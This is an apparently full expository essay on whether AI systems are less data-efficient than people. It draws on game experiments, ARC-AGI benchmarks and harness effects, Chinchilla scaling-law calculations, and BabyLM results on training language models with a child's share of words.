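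Whether rehearsal should count as experience is debatable, as it is with AlphaZero's self-play. If simulated moves count, as Byrnes argued for AlphaZero's imagined games, EfficientZero has 17 years of practice.

EfficientZero also beat the human score on only 14 of the 26 games. It scored 809 on Alien, where the human score was 7,128, and 97 on Private Eye, where the human score was 69,571. Progress on some of these games has been slow. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026), the best of four programs scored about 1,205 on Alien.

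Rehearsal only helps with what a program already has some experience of. If points come only after a long series of correct actions, a program that explores at random may use up its two hours without scoring any, whereas a person who sees a key and a locked door already has a good idea of what to try.

### Hiding what people know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much such knowledge helps. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, fetches a key and reaches a door. They then changed how things looked but kept the layout and the shortest solution the same. For each version they recruited 120 new players, told them nothing about the goal and recorded how long they took.

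| Change to the game | Average time |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes |
| Objects appear as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Objects have misleading looks, such as coins that kill | 6.1 minutes |
| Empty space is disguised and every platform looks different | 7.6 minutes |
| Plain blocks everywhere hide which ones matter | 7.7 minutes |
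| All these visual cues are hidden | 20 minutes |

General assumptions mattered more than specific knowledge. Players who didn't recognise a key could still manage, because they went to look at anything that stood out. When decoy blocks covered the platforms, players no longer knew where to look. They did about as badly when they couldn't assume that similar things behave alike, because they had to learn about each platform separately.

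With every cue hidden, people moved almost at random and died about 40 times on average, compared with three in the original game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. The figure of 20 minutes therefore probably understates the difficulty.

Changes to physics and controls had smaller effects. Players took about three minutes when Dubey and colleagues either turned the whole game on its side or reversed the arrow keys. The researchers also made a version that combined hidden cues with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, and they found it extremely hard even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

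To check whether the new versions were simply harder to see, the researchers tested a reinforcement learning program on similar changes to a smaller game, since the full game was too hard for it. Hiding what objects were, where they were or where one could walk made no significant difference to the program, but making similar things look different doubled the number of actions it needed. The program used a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, so it too was built to treat things that look alike as alike.

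These results allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap between people and the program comes from visual knowledge. People finished the smaller game in about 3,000 actions, while the program needed about 4 million, over 1,300 times as many. Hiding all visual cues in the larger game slowed people 11-fold. If it did the same in the smaller game, people would need about 33,000 actions, and the program would still need about 120 times as many. The rest of the gap could come from a better way of learning or from knowledge people could still use without the visual cues, such as how gravity works or that games have goals. The original gap would also have been smaller with a more data-efficient program.

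Assumptions can also mislead people. Dubey and colleagues made a simple game with a princess in plain view and rewards hidden in empty space. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program acting at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Giving a program human assumptions

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) ran the opposite experiment in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*. They built human assumptions into a program called EMPA and compared it with 300 people on 90 simple video games. Objects appeared as plain coloured blocks, so people couldn't recognise keys or monsters, but they still usually learned a game within 1,000 actions.

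EMPA starts with the assumption that a game consists of objects of various kinds, some of which move by themselves or chase others. Things happen when objects touch, and each kind of object always behaves in the same way. A game ends when the count of some kind of object reaches zero. These assumptions still leave more than 3.6e37 possibilities with only ten kinds of object.

The program gives each possible set of rules a probability based on how well those rules explain what has happened so far. It explores by bringing together kinds of objects that haven't yet touched. When it has enough information, it simulates the game under the most probable rules and searches for a way to win, breaking the goal into smaller ones.

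Tsividis and colleagues measured learning efficiency as

(levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / actions taken).

EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games, and more efficient than people on about two thirds of them. An improved deep Q-network was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 actions, while the network took 250,000 actions to finish two and never finished the others.

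EMPA had help that people lacked. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of an image. More importantly, the games were written in the same description language that EMPA uses for its guesses, so the right rules were normally among the possibilities it considered. Tsividis and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the approach would work as well in worlds that fit its assumptions less closely.

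EMPA's lead over a deep Q-network comes partly from its assumptions and partly from how it explores and plans. Good assumptions reduce the experience a learner needs only if it can use them to decide what to try. When the researchers replaced EMPA's directed exploration with mostly random exploration, it failed on many games even though it considered the same possible rules.

Together, the two studies show that prior knowledge causes much of the human advantage in these games. People learn much more slowly when they can't apply it, and a program that has something similar can learn about as fast as they do. Neither study shows that prior knowledge explains the whole gap, or that people and deep networks learn equally well from the same starting point.

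In a discussion with Byrnes, one commenter objected that EMPA is not evidence about deep learning's inefficiency because it doesn't use deep learning. Another replied that EMPA still suggests that people learn quickly because of their priors, not because of an exceptional learning algorithm. The reply is fair for simple games, where known methods were enough once the program had suitable assumptions. But someone had to write those assumptions by hand, and deep networks would need a way to acquire them.

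People seem to get their prior knowledge from both evolution and early life. Dubey and colleagues cite research showing that two-month-old infants already expect objects to move as connected wholes, whereas the ability to quickly recognise individual objects emerges at about 18 to 24 months. Knowing what a ladder is for comes from experience, so it is part of a person's lifetime of learning, which a count of minutes spent on one game leaves out.

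### ARC puzzles

In 2019, François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles designed to limit the role of learned knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and counting, and each has a different rule.

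*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first version. They take about 300 seconds on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025. At 1e15 FLOP/s, these times correspond to 3e16 and 3e17 FLOP. The foundation tested ARC-AGI-2 on more than 400 untrained people to make sure that every puzzle was solvable, but this doesn't mean that a typical person solves them all.

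Machines have improved on these puzzles in several ways. In 2020, the winner of the first competition solved about 20% of the private test puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, the leading method continued training a network on each puzzle's examples before answering, and the top score reached 53.5%. Language models that answered immediately did poorly regardless of size. The breakthrough for language models came with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering and so use more compute at run time.

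Small specialised programs can solve some puzzles without large amounts of compute. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) lists several. TRM, a network with only 7 million parameters that repeatedly refines its answer, solves about 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, which works on one puzzle at a time and looks for a short description of it, solves about 20–34% of ARC-AGI-1.

One pass of TRM over the largest grid would take about 1e10 FLOP if every cell used every parameter. Even 100,000 passes would use less compute than a brain does in 30 seconds. TRM doesn't perform as well as a capable person, so this isn't a matching compute. Its performance drops steeply on the second version, which suggests that its method doesn't extend easily to harder puzzles.

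The form of the input also affects performance. A language model usually receives a grid as a string of numbers, while a person sees shapes. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) treats each puzzle as turning one image into another and uses methods from computer vision. Its models are competitive with other recent approaches and orders of magnitude smaller than most systems based on language models. A network designed for images has useful assumptions about space built in, much as Wei's grid layout made multiplication easy for a tiny network. People may therefore have an advantage even on abstract puzzles because they use a visual system to look at them.

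High scores by large models are harder to interpret because the models may have trained on similar puzzles. A model that has seen enough of them doesn't need to learn much from the few examples in a new one. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, then repeat this millions of times. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, deliberately or not. Its evidence includes a test in which Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning used the benchmark's number code for colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt hadn't mentioned the benchmark or the code.

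Competition entries offer somewhat better control over compute because, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, they run under strict limits. In 2025, the winning entry on ARC-AGI-2 used a model with 4 billion parameters and scored 24%. It relied on artificial practice puzzles and extra training during the test, so its experience was not limited even though its compute was.

### Counting actions

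The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of games instead of fixed puzzles. Players see a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. They get no explanation of the goal or the controls. The games avoid letters, numbers and recognisable pictures, but keep basic ideas such as objects, gravity and things that pursue goals. Compared with Dubey and colleagues' experiment, this is like hiding what things are but leaving the more general cues.

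The foundation paid members of the public $115–140 to attend a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game. The statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that, for each game, at least two of the ten completed every level. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes.

A score depends on how many actions a player needs, compared with people seeing the game for the first time. *VISTA* (2026) gives the formula for a completed level as

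level score = the smaller of 1.15 and (h/a)²,

where *a* is the player's number of actions and *h* is the median number among people who completed the level. A program that takes twice as many actions as the median gets 25%, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%. In official tests, the foundation stops a program at that point. Unfinished levels score zero. Later levels count for more, with level 2 worth twice as much as level 1, and so on.

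Suppose a game has five levels, whose weights add up to 15, and a program finishes the first three. It matches the human median number of actions on levels 1 and 3 but takes twice as many on level 2. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1) / 15, or 30%.

The median leaves out people who never finished a level, so it describes only successful players. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48%. Scores from before 14 April 2026 aren't directly comparable with later ones. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) explains that on that date the foundation changed the human baseline from the second-best player to the median and issued new versions of fifteen games.

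The score counts only actions that affect the game, and a model may reason for any length of time between them. The benchmark is therefore a good measure of how much new experience a player needs, but a poor measure of how much compute it uses.

The best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In an earlier competition, a much simpler program scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It used a small network to learn which actions would change the screen, then tried those actions in search of a solution. The two scores come from different games and the program's was earned under earlier rules, but the gap suggests that the language models scored low for some reason other than a lack of compute.

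### One model, two harnesses

Part of the problem was the harness, the software that manages what a model sees and remembers during a test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol scored so poorly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It could still see its past moves and brief notes, but the harness deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

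OpenAI changed both settings so that its harness kept the reasoning and summarised a long history instead of cutting it off. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but a similar change also had a large effect when the foundation tested OpenAI's next model.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for that model on two harnesses on the same day. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long histories. The scores and total costs below are for private games, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

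| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

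With the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. When Astra solved a game with both harnesses at the same level of effort, it used 49% fewer tokens overall with the Provider Adapter. Astra did better with less computation because it didn't have to repeat its work. We can therefore treat a harness as part of the algorithm, and a better harness as an improvement in algorithmic efficiency.

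The result also means that earlier low scores on the Standard harness may reflect poor learning, poor note-taking or both. The human testers had no scratch pad, but they remembered what they had been thinking a moment before. The Provider Adapter brings a model closer to that condition, so it is fairer for comparing models with people. The Standard harness is better for comparing models with one another, because every company's model gets the same interface.

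Some harnesses supply strategies as well as memory. The foundation found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one developed by researchers at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. The researchers had designed their harness around a few public games, and their strategies worked on some others but not on all. When a harness contains strategies for the test, the people who wrote it deserve part of the credit for the score. This objection applies much less to the Provider Adapter, because preserving a model's reasoning is a general feature that OpenAI also uses in its products.

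The harness also doesn't account for most of the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the private games, because the lower score came from the Standard harness. A rough comparison of all four combinations looks like this:

| | Official or Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
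|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The total difference is 86.6 points. Changing the harness first adds 25 points, and then changing the model adds 61.6. Changing the model first adds 49.4 points, and then changing the harness adds 37.2. The harness's share is therefore 29% or 43%, depending on the order, as with hardware and software in chess. The public games are easier, which raises GPT-5.6 Sol's score, so the model's true share is probably larger.

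With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra also used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the benchmark's release, the foundation had expected programs to need many more actions than people, even when they succeeded. If we count only experience within the game, Astra is more data-efficient on these games than the people who completed them.

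That condition matters because the score doesn't account for what a model learned in training. Astra uses knowledge from its training, just as people use knowledge from their lives, and training on similar games would give it a further advantage. The private games differ from the public ones by design, so memorised solutions are unlikely, but we can't tell from a high score how much relevant practice a model has had. ARC Prize also cautions that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world, and doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence.

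### What a game costs

Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for the 55 games in the private set, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize says human testers earned about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. At that rate, having ten people attempt a game would cost about $128, and the benchmark is designed so that at least two of them would solve it.

Neither price measures compute. People are paid for their time and willingness to take part. The model's price includes hardware, staff and profit, and a company can change it without changing the model. ARC Prize also calculates that the energy a brain uses would cost about 0.067 cents per game. Comparing this with Astra's $342 would greatly exaggerate the brain's advantage, because electricity is only part of the model's price.

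We can estimate compute very roughly by assuming a price of $10 per million tokens and a model with 100 billion active parameters. Then $342 buys 34 million tokens, which take about 7e18 FLOP. A brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s for 8.1 minutes performs about 5e17 FLOP. The efficiency ratio would be about 0.07, meaning the brain used less compute, though Astra also played better than the median person. The assumed price and model size could each be wrong by a factor of ten, and the brain estimate by a factor of a hundred, so Astra could be the more efficient of the two. Even then, its advantage would probably be far smaller than Stockfish 8's factor of millions at chess.

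## Learning a language

Before a language model is given an unfamiliar game, it has trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The gap in experience between people and AI is larger in language than in any of the games above. Researchers have also measured how a language model's performance depends on its size and on the amount of text it trains on, so we can test whether computation can replace experience.

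### A child's words and a model's tokens

Children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025). That figure is a generous round number. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, cites recordings suggesting that young children hear a few million words a year from adults, which would come to tens of millions by age twelve. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimates that people hear and read 200 million words by adulthood, assuming about 2,000 words an hour.

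An English word is about 1.3 tokens, so 100 million words is about 130 million tokens. The table compares this with the training text of some open models, using the post's figures.

| Learner | Tokens | Multiple of the child's |
|---|---|---|
| Child, to age 12 | 1.3e8 | 1 |
| Adult, Patel's estimate | 2e8 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.48e13 | 110,000 |
| Llama 3.1 | 1.5e13 | 120,000 |
| Qwen 3 | 3.6e13 | 280,000 |
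| Llama 4 Scout | 4e13 | 310,000 |

Patel thinks the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. At the upper end of that range, they would see close to a million times as much language as a person does. Warstadt and colleagues estimate that the gap is only 1,000 to 10,000 times, which fits models trained on 100 billion to a trillion words.

The gap in learning compute is much smaller. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, took about 3.6e25 FLOP. Patel puts the largest current models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. If one of them uses a tenth of its parameters for each token and trains on 100 trillion tokens, its training takes 3e26 FLOP. Erdil estimates that a human lifetime takes 1e23 to 1e25 FLOP, so Llama 3.1 used between 4 and 360 times as much as a person, and the larger model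 would use between 30 and 3,000 times as much.

A child does far more computation per word. If a brain runs at 1e15 FLOP/s, it performs 3.8e23 FLOP in twelve years, or about 3e15 for each token the child hears. Llama 3.1 used 2.4e12 FLOP per token, less than a thousandth as much. Most of the brain's computation serves other functions, such as seeing and moving, but if 1% of it serves language, the brain still uses about twelve times as much per token as the model. Perhaps this extra computation is why children need so few words.

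The comparison is also between learners with different abilities. Language models can write software and answer questions about tax law, which most twelve-year-olds can't, and some of the trillions of training tokens go toward those abilities. To find out how much text a model needs to learn language alone, we would need to train models on as many words as a child encounters and test them on what children can do.

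### What an infinitely large model would save

Researchers usually measure a language model by its loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to the losses of many models. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after a model from the same work:

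L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and endless text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from a finite model, and B/D^b is the extra loss from finite text.

Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of compute. Since compute is proportional to N × D, doubling the model's size means halving its text. At the best split, a slight increase in size reduces one term by exactly as much as the lost text increases the other, which gives

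a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b.

The size term is therefore b/a times the data term, and the two together equal (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. Now let the model become infinitely large, so that the size term disappears. To reach the same loss with a smaller amount of text, D′, the data term alone has to equal that sum:

B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b, so D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b).

Only the two exponents matter. Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the original fit in a 2024 replication. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fitted the same formula to new models.

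| Fit | a | b | Data saved by an infinitely large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5-fold |
| Replication, 2024 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1-fold |
| Qin and colleagues, 2026 | 0.283 | 0.435 | 8.5-fold |

The exponents are uncertain, but the saving only ranges from about 6-fold to 13-fold across the 95% confidence intervals that Qin and colleagues give for theirs.

Patel argues that people must be "on a different scaling curve altogether", because they seem to be thousands to millions of times more data-efficient than models, and larger models could make up only a factor of about ten.

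Making the model larger saves little data because the best split of compute between model size and data already balances the size and data terms of the loss. With the original constants, the size term is about 0.8 times the data term. It would have to be 24 times the data term for an infinitely large model to reduce the data needed 100,000-fold.

Developers often use a smaller model and more text than the law's optimal split, because smaller models are cheaper to run. For a model a tenth of the optimal size, trained on ten times the optimal amount of text, the original constants give a saving of about 200-fold. Patel's factor of ten is too low for models like this, but 200 is still far below 100,000.

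We can also use the law to check a common explanation for human data efficiency, that the brain is a much larger network. The LessWrong post compares the brain's roughly 150 trillion synapses with a rumoured 10 trillion parameters for one of the largest models. If a synapse counts as one parameter, which is very uncertain, the brain is 15 times larger. Making a model 15 times larger than it would be under the best split would cut the text it needs by a factor of about four.

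Nobody has placed a person on this curve, though. Language models from 2022 already predicted the next token better than people do, so a person who has heard or read 200 million words doesn't match a large model's loss. People match or beat models at other tasks, such as understanding what a speaker means. The Chinchilla law is therefore good evidence that making a model larger won't by itself let it predict text equally well after training on 100,000 times less text. It is weaker evidence about people, who learn language for purposes other than predicting text.

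### Training with little text and plenty of compute

The Chinchilla law describes models that see each token once and train in one standard way. This approach suits a developer with more text than compute. A developer with little text and plenty of compute would train on the same text repeatedly and change the training method to get more from it.

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites research by Muennighoff and colleagues in which training a language model with up to four passes over a text was nearly as good as training it on the same total amount of fresh text. After four passes, the benefit of repetition fell quickly.

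Qin and colleagues measured this decline in models with 14 million to 600 million parameters. They replaced D in the Chinchilla law with an effective amount of text, in which each repeated token counts as a fraction of a fresh one. The total benefit of repetition is limited, however many passes the model makes. For a model with 600 million parameters and 20 fresh tokens per parameter, their fit implies that endless repetition helps about as much as adding fresh text four times the length of the original. For a model with 100 billion parameters and the same ratio, it helps only as much as adding fresh text half the length of the original. Paraphrasing the text with another model helped small models, but their projections suggest that it does little for models with 7 billion parameters or more.

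The limit on how much repetition can help rises when a model has little text for its size, as the brain does. If we extend the fit to a network with 100 trillion parameters and a child's 130 million tokens, endless repetition helps about as much as adding 30 times that amount of new text. Together with the 8.5-fold saving from size, this gives a total saving of about 260-fold. The network would predict text about as well as an ordinary model trained on 34 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth of Llama 4 Scout's training text. This is only a rough guide, because it extrapolates to a network more than 100,000 times larger than the largest one Qin and colleagues trained.

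It may also be too optimistic. In the Chinchilla law, a shortage of text raises a large model's loss exactly as much as a small model's. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that when text is repeated, a shortage raises a large model's loss more. A formula in which model size and data interact fitted their results much better.

Other methods can improve on plain repetition. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 200 million tokens of web text, the same amount as Patel's estimate for an adult, with no limit on compute. With the usual training settings, models that were too large or made too many passes over the text overfitted, meaning they memorised the text and became worse at predicting anything new.

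Kim and colleagues reduced overfitting by increasing weight decay, a setting that pulls a network's weights towards zero. The best value for their largest models was over 30 times the usual one. Loss then kept falling as the models grew. They also trained several networks separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. They measured each improvement by how much more text the usual method would need to match it.

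| Method, with 200 million tokens | Saving, best actually trained | Saving, projected with infinite compute |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay | 2.09-fold | 2.29-fold |
| Strong weight decay and ensembling | 3.75-fold | 5.17-fold |

The usual method in this comparison already included repeated passes and a well-chosen model size, so these savings are in addition to some of the gains from repetition. The savings stayed about the same when Kim and colleagues increased the text to as much as 1.6 billion tokens.

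The best ensemble had five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each. If each made 16 passes over the text, training them took about 1.3e20 FLOP. A brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s performs more than 4,000 times as many operations by the age of eighteen. The experiment therefore used far less compute than a person does, although the projections suggest that more compute used in the same way would add little.

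The data savings were larger for a model that had already been trained extensively. Kim and colleagues took a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and trained it further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained in the standard way on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. They describe this as a 17.5-fold saving. Nearly two fifths of the ensemble's improvement over standard training on 4 billion tokens came from updating the weights after smaller batches of text, so the standard settings were a weak baseline.

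Xu and colleagues saved a further factor of about 1.3 by hiding random tokens from the model during part of its training. The LessWrong post describes another method, from Yang and colleagues, in which a model learns how related documents differ and then writes new ones. This method gave up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have given.

Nearly all of these methods use more compute to learn from less text. None reduces the text needed by anything close to a factor of 100,000, but researchers have worked on the problem for only a few years, because until recently collecting more text was cheaper.

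### Models trained on a child's share of words

In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, researchers train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. One of its main tests, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in a single point of grammar, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability.

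*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models in the 2025 challenge did about as well on this test as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Most of the trillions of tokens are therefore unnecessary for learning basic grammar. But all the models scored below people on GLUE, a set of tests of meaning, such as whether one sentence follows from another. In a separate test, models trained on 100 million words were also much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unspoken rules of conversation.

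Even the grammar results are less impressive than they look. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared several studies and found that models trained on realistic amounts of text generally score below people on tests of syntax. The tests may also favour models, because a model only has to pick the correct sentence from a pair, while a person can tell that a sentence is wrong without seeing a correct version beside it.

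Bazin and colleagues add that most of the models they reviewed made between three and ten passes over their text, whereas a child hears each sentence once. The text is also often unlike what children hear. In the winning entry of the second challenge, only about 10% of it was speech directed at children. Using more realistic text had mixed effects, and presenting the text in order of difficulty didn't consistently help.

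Giving the models a richer experience did not help either. The 2025 BabyLM competition let researchers use a larger model to correct or score their model's writing, or train their model on pictures as well as words. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that no model trained with this feedback beat the best text-only models, and no model trained with pictures beat the organisers' own baselines. The pictures came with fixed captions and a pretrained image network, so this is weak evidence about what a child gains from seeing.

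The models also lack an ability that often lets large models pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite research suggesting that the mechanism behind this ability develops only after a model has processed 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is more than the challenge allows even with repeated passes.

A lack of compute might explain why BabyLM models fall short. One of the strongest, GPT-BERT, has about 120 million parameters and was trained on 1.6 billion tokens, using about 1.2e18 FLOP. A brain performs 300,000 times as much computation in twelve years. However, in 2025, models that used more compute didn't reliably score higher, except among those with teachers. The most successful changes were to the network's design or to what it had to predict.

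Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, tested the effect of compute more directly by training models with 13 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 10 million to 100 million words. Grammar scores rose with model size and then levelled off, and on the smallest amounts of text they fell for the largest models. Scores on a test of knowledge about things, such as an animal's properties, kept rising up to larger model sizes, probably because larger models can store more facts.

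They then increased compute without adding many parameters by passing each token through the same layer repeatedly. When trained on 10 million words, a model that used its layer 16 times averaged 46.2% across three tests, compared with 45.1% for the best ordinary model. Using the layer more than 16 times lowered the scores slightly. Extra compute helped a little, but the known ways of using it stop helping long before a model has used as much compute as a child's brain.

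### Priors, size, rehearsal or a different algorithm

If neither size nor repetition closes the gap, something else must account for most of it, and in 2026 researchers and writers disagreed about what.

The LessWrong post attributes the gap to several ordinary causes: people start new tasks with rich prior knowledge, the brain is a very large network trained on very little data, and people rehearse experiences in their minds in a way language models don't. On this view, familiar methods could close most of the gap, usually by using more compute. Steven Byrnes replied that the brain uses a learning algorithm that nobody has yet discovered and that is much more data-efficient than deep learning. Patel also thinks something fundamental is different, mainly because of his calculation with the Chinchilla law.

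Part of the argument about priors concerns what a child sees and feels. When a child learns the word "zebra", she already knows what animals are and can see the stripes, while a model trained only on text has to work out the meaning from other words. The post estimates how much a child sees by age twelve. The eye sends information through about a million nerve fibres at roughly 10 bits per second each. Two eyes see mostly the same things, so the second adds only about 20%. Over 2e8 waking seconds, this comes to

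1e6 × 10 × 1.2 × 2e8 = 2.4e15 bits.

A corpus of 40 trillion tokens contains about 1.6e14 bits if each token carries 4 bits of information, so the child receives about 15 times as much information as the model. Patel estimates that everything a person senses by adulthood amounts to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, hundreds of times fewer than the corpus contains. The two estimates differ because nobody knows how many tokens a second of sight is equivalent to.

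Byrnes avoids this problem by pointing to people who are born blind or deafblind. He estimates that vision supplies more than 99% of the information the brain receives from the senses, yet people who have never been able to see are about as intelligent as everyone else, except at tasks that directly require sight or hearing. Patel makes a similar point about deaf people who communicate by signing and reading. They may encounter far fewer than 200 million words and still develop full general intelligence.

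This is a strong objection to explaining human data efficiency by the quantity of sensory data. The senses may still play a smaller role, since a deafblind child learns through touch and movement that the world contains solid objects and other people, and a little of the right experience may be enough. Byrnes adds that a fair count would also include the images that leading models train on.

Linguists have argued for decades about another kind of prior, inherited knowledge. Noam Chomsky held that the speech children hear fits too many possible grammars for them to find the right one without inborn constraints specific to language. BabyLM models succeed at basic grammar with no such constraints built in, which shows that a learner can acquire that much without them. Their failures on harder tests mean that some inherited knowledge may still help children learn language.

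A useful prior may not need to be about language. In an experiment the post describes, Lee and colleagues trained a model on 160 million tokens of artificial patterns before training it on any text. Each pattern followed a hidden rule that the model had to infer. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than one without this preparation, and starting with the patterns helped more than starting with ten times as many tokens of web text. The gain is modest, but it came from simple rules that would fit easily in a genome.

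Patel's further objection to explanations based on priors is that even a fully trained model needs a lot of data for each new skill. Companies hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes, and models may attempt a single practice task hundreds or thousands of times. An educated person doesn't need 100 teachers to learn another programming language. The post points out that a large model can use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once. Both observations are accurate because they describe different kinds of learning. A model learns quickly from its prompt but slowly when training has to change its weights, whereas people often retain what they learn quickly.

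Rehearsal might explain some of this difference. EfficientZero needed far less play once it could practise inside its own model of a game. The post cites a more recent example, Dreamer 4, which learned to find diamonds in the game Minecraft by practising inside a model it had built from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It did much better than earlier programs that used 100 times as much data. Language models practise mostly on real tasks, such as running code and checking the result. This makes sense for programming, since running a program usually takes less computation and is more accurate than predicting what it will do. Rehearsal would help more with tasks where feedback is slow or expensive.

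Byrnes thinks rehearsal and repeated passes should count as experience, as he counts AlphaZero's games against itself. BabyLM's organisers took the opposite view in the first two challenges and allowed unlimited passes, because people can keep learning from their memories. They later set a limit of ten passes. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers gave no evidence that children learn grammar by replaying sentences.

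Byrnes considers it coherent but wrong to explain the brain as an enormous language model. He points out that people keep learning throughout life and plan with a model of the world, and that the circuits of the cortex look nothing like transformer layers. These differences are real, but we can't tell from them which, if any, lets people learn from less data.

Size is the weakest explanation for language, since under the Chinchilla law a brain-sized network would reduce the data needed by only a small factor. Priors and rehearsal have better support, but most of it comes from games. No one has shown that the two together could make a model learn language as well as a child does from the same number of words. Either Byrnes's missing algorithm or an inherited starting point that helps the brain learn would explain the remaining gap, and comparing word counts can't distinguish between them.

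### How quickly language models become more efficient

Methods for training language models have quickly become more compute-efficient. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute required to predict text equally well halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

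Much of that gain depends on scale. In 2025, Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the period's innovations on small models and combined the results with other published estimates. They could account for less than a 100-fold improvement, compared with the 22,000-fold implied by the earlier estimate. Most of the difference came from the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. The advantage of transformers grows with compute, so it is modest in a small model and very large in a leading one. Allowing for this, the researchers could explain a 6,930-fold gain. A yearly rate of improvement therefore applies only at a particular scale, and small models have improved much more slowly than the headline figure suggests.

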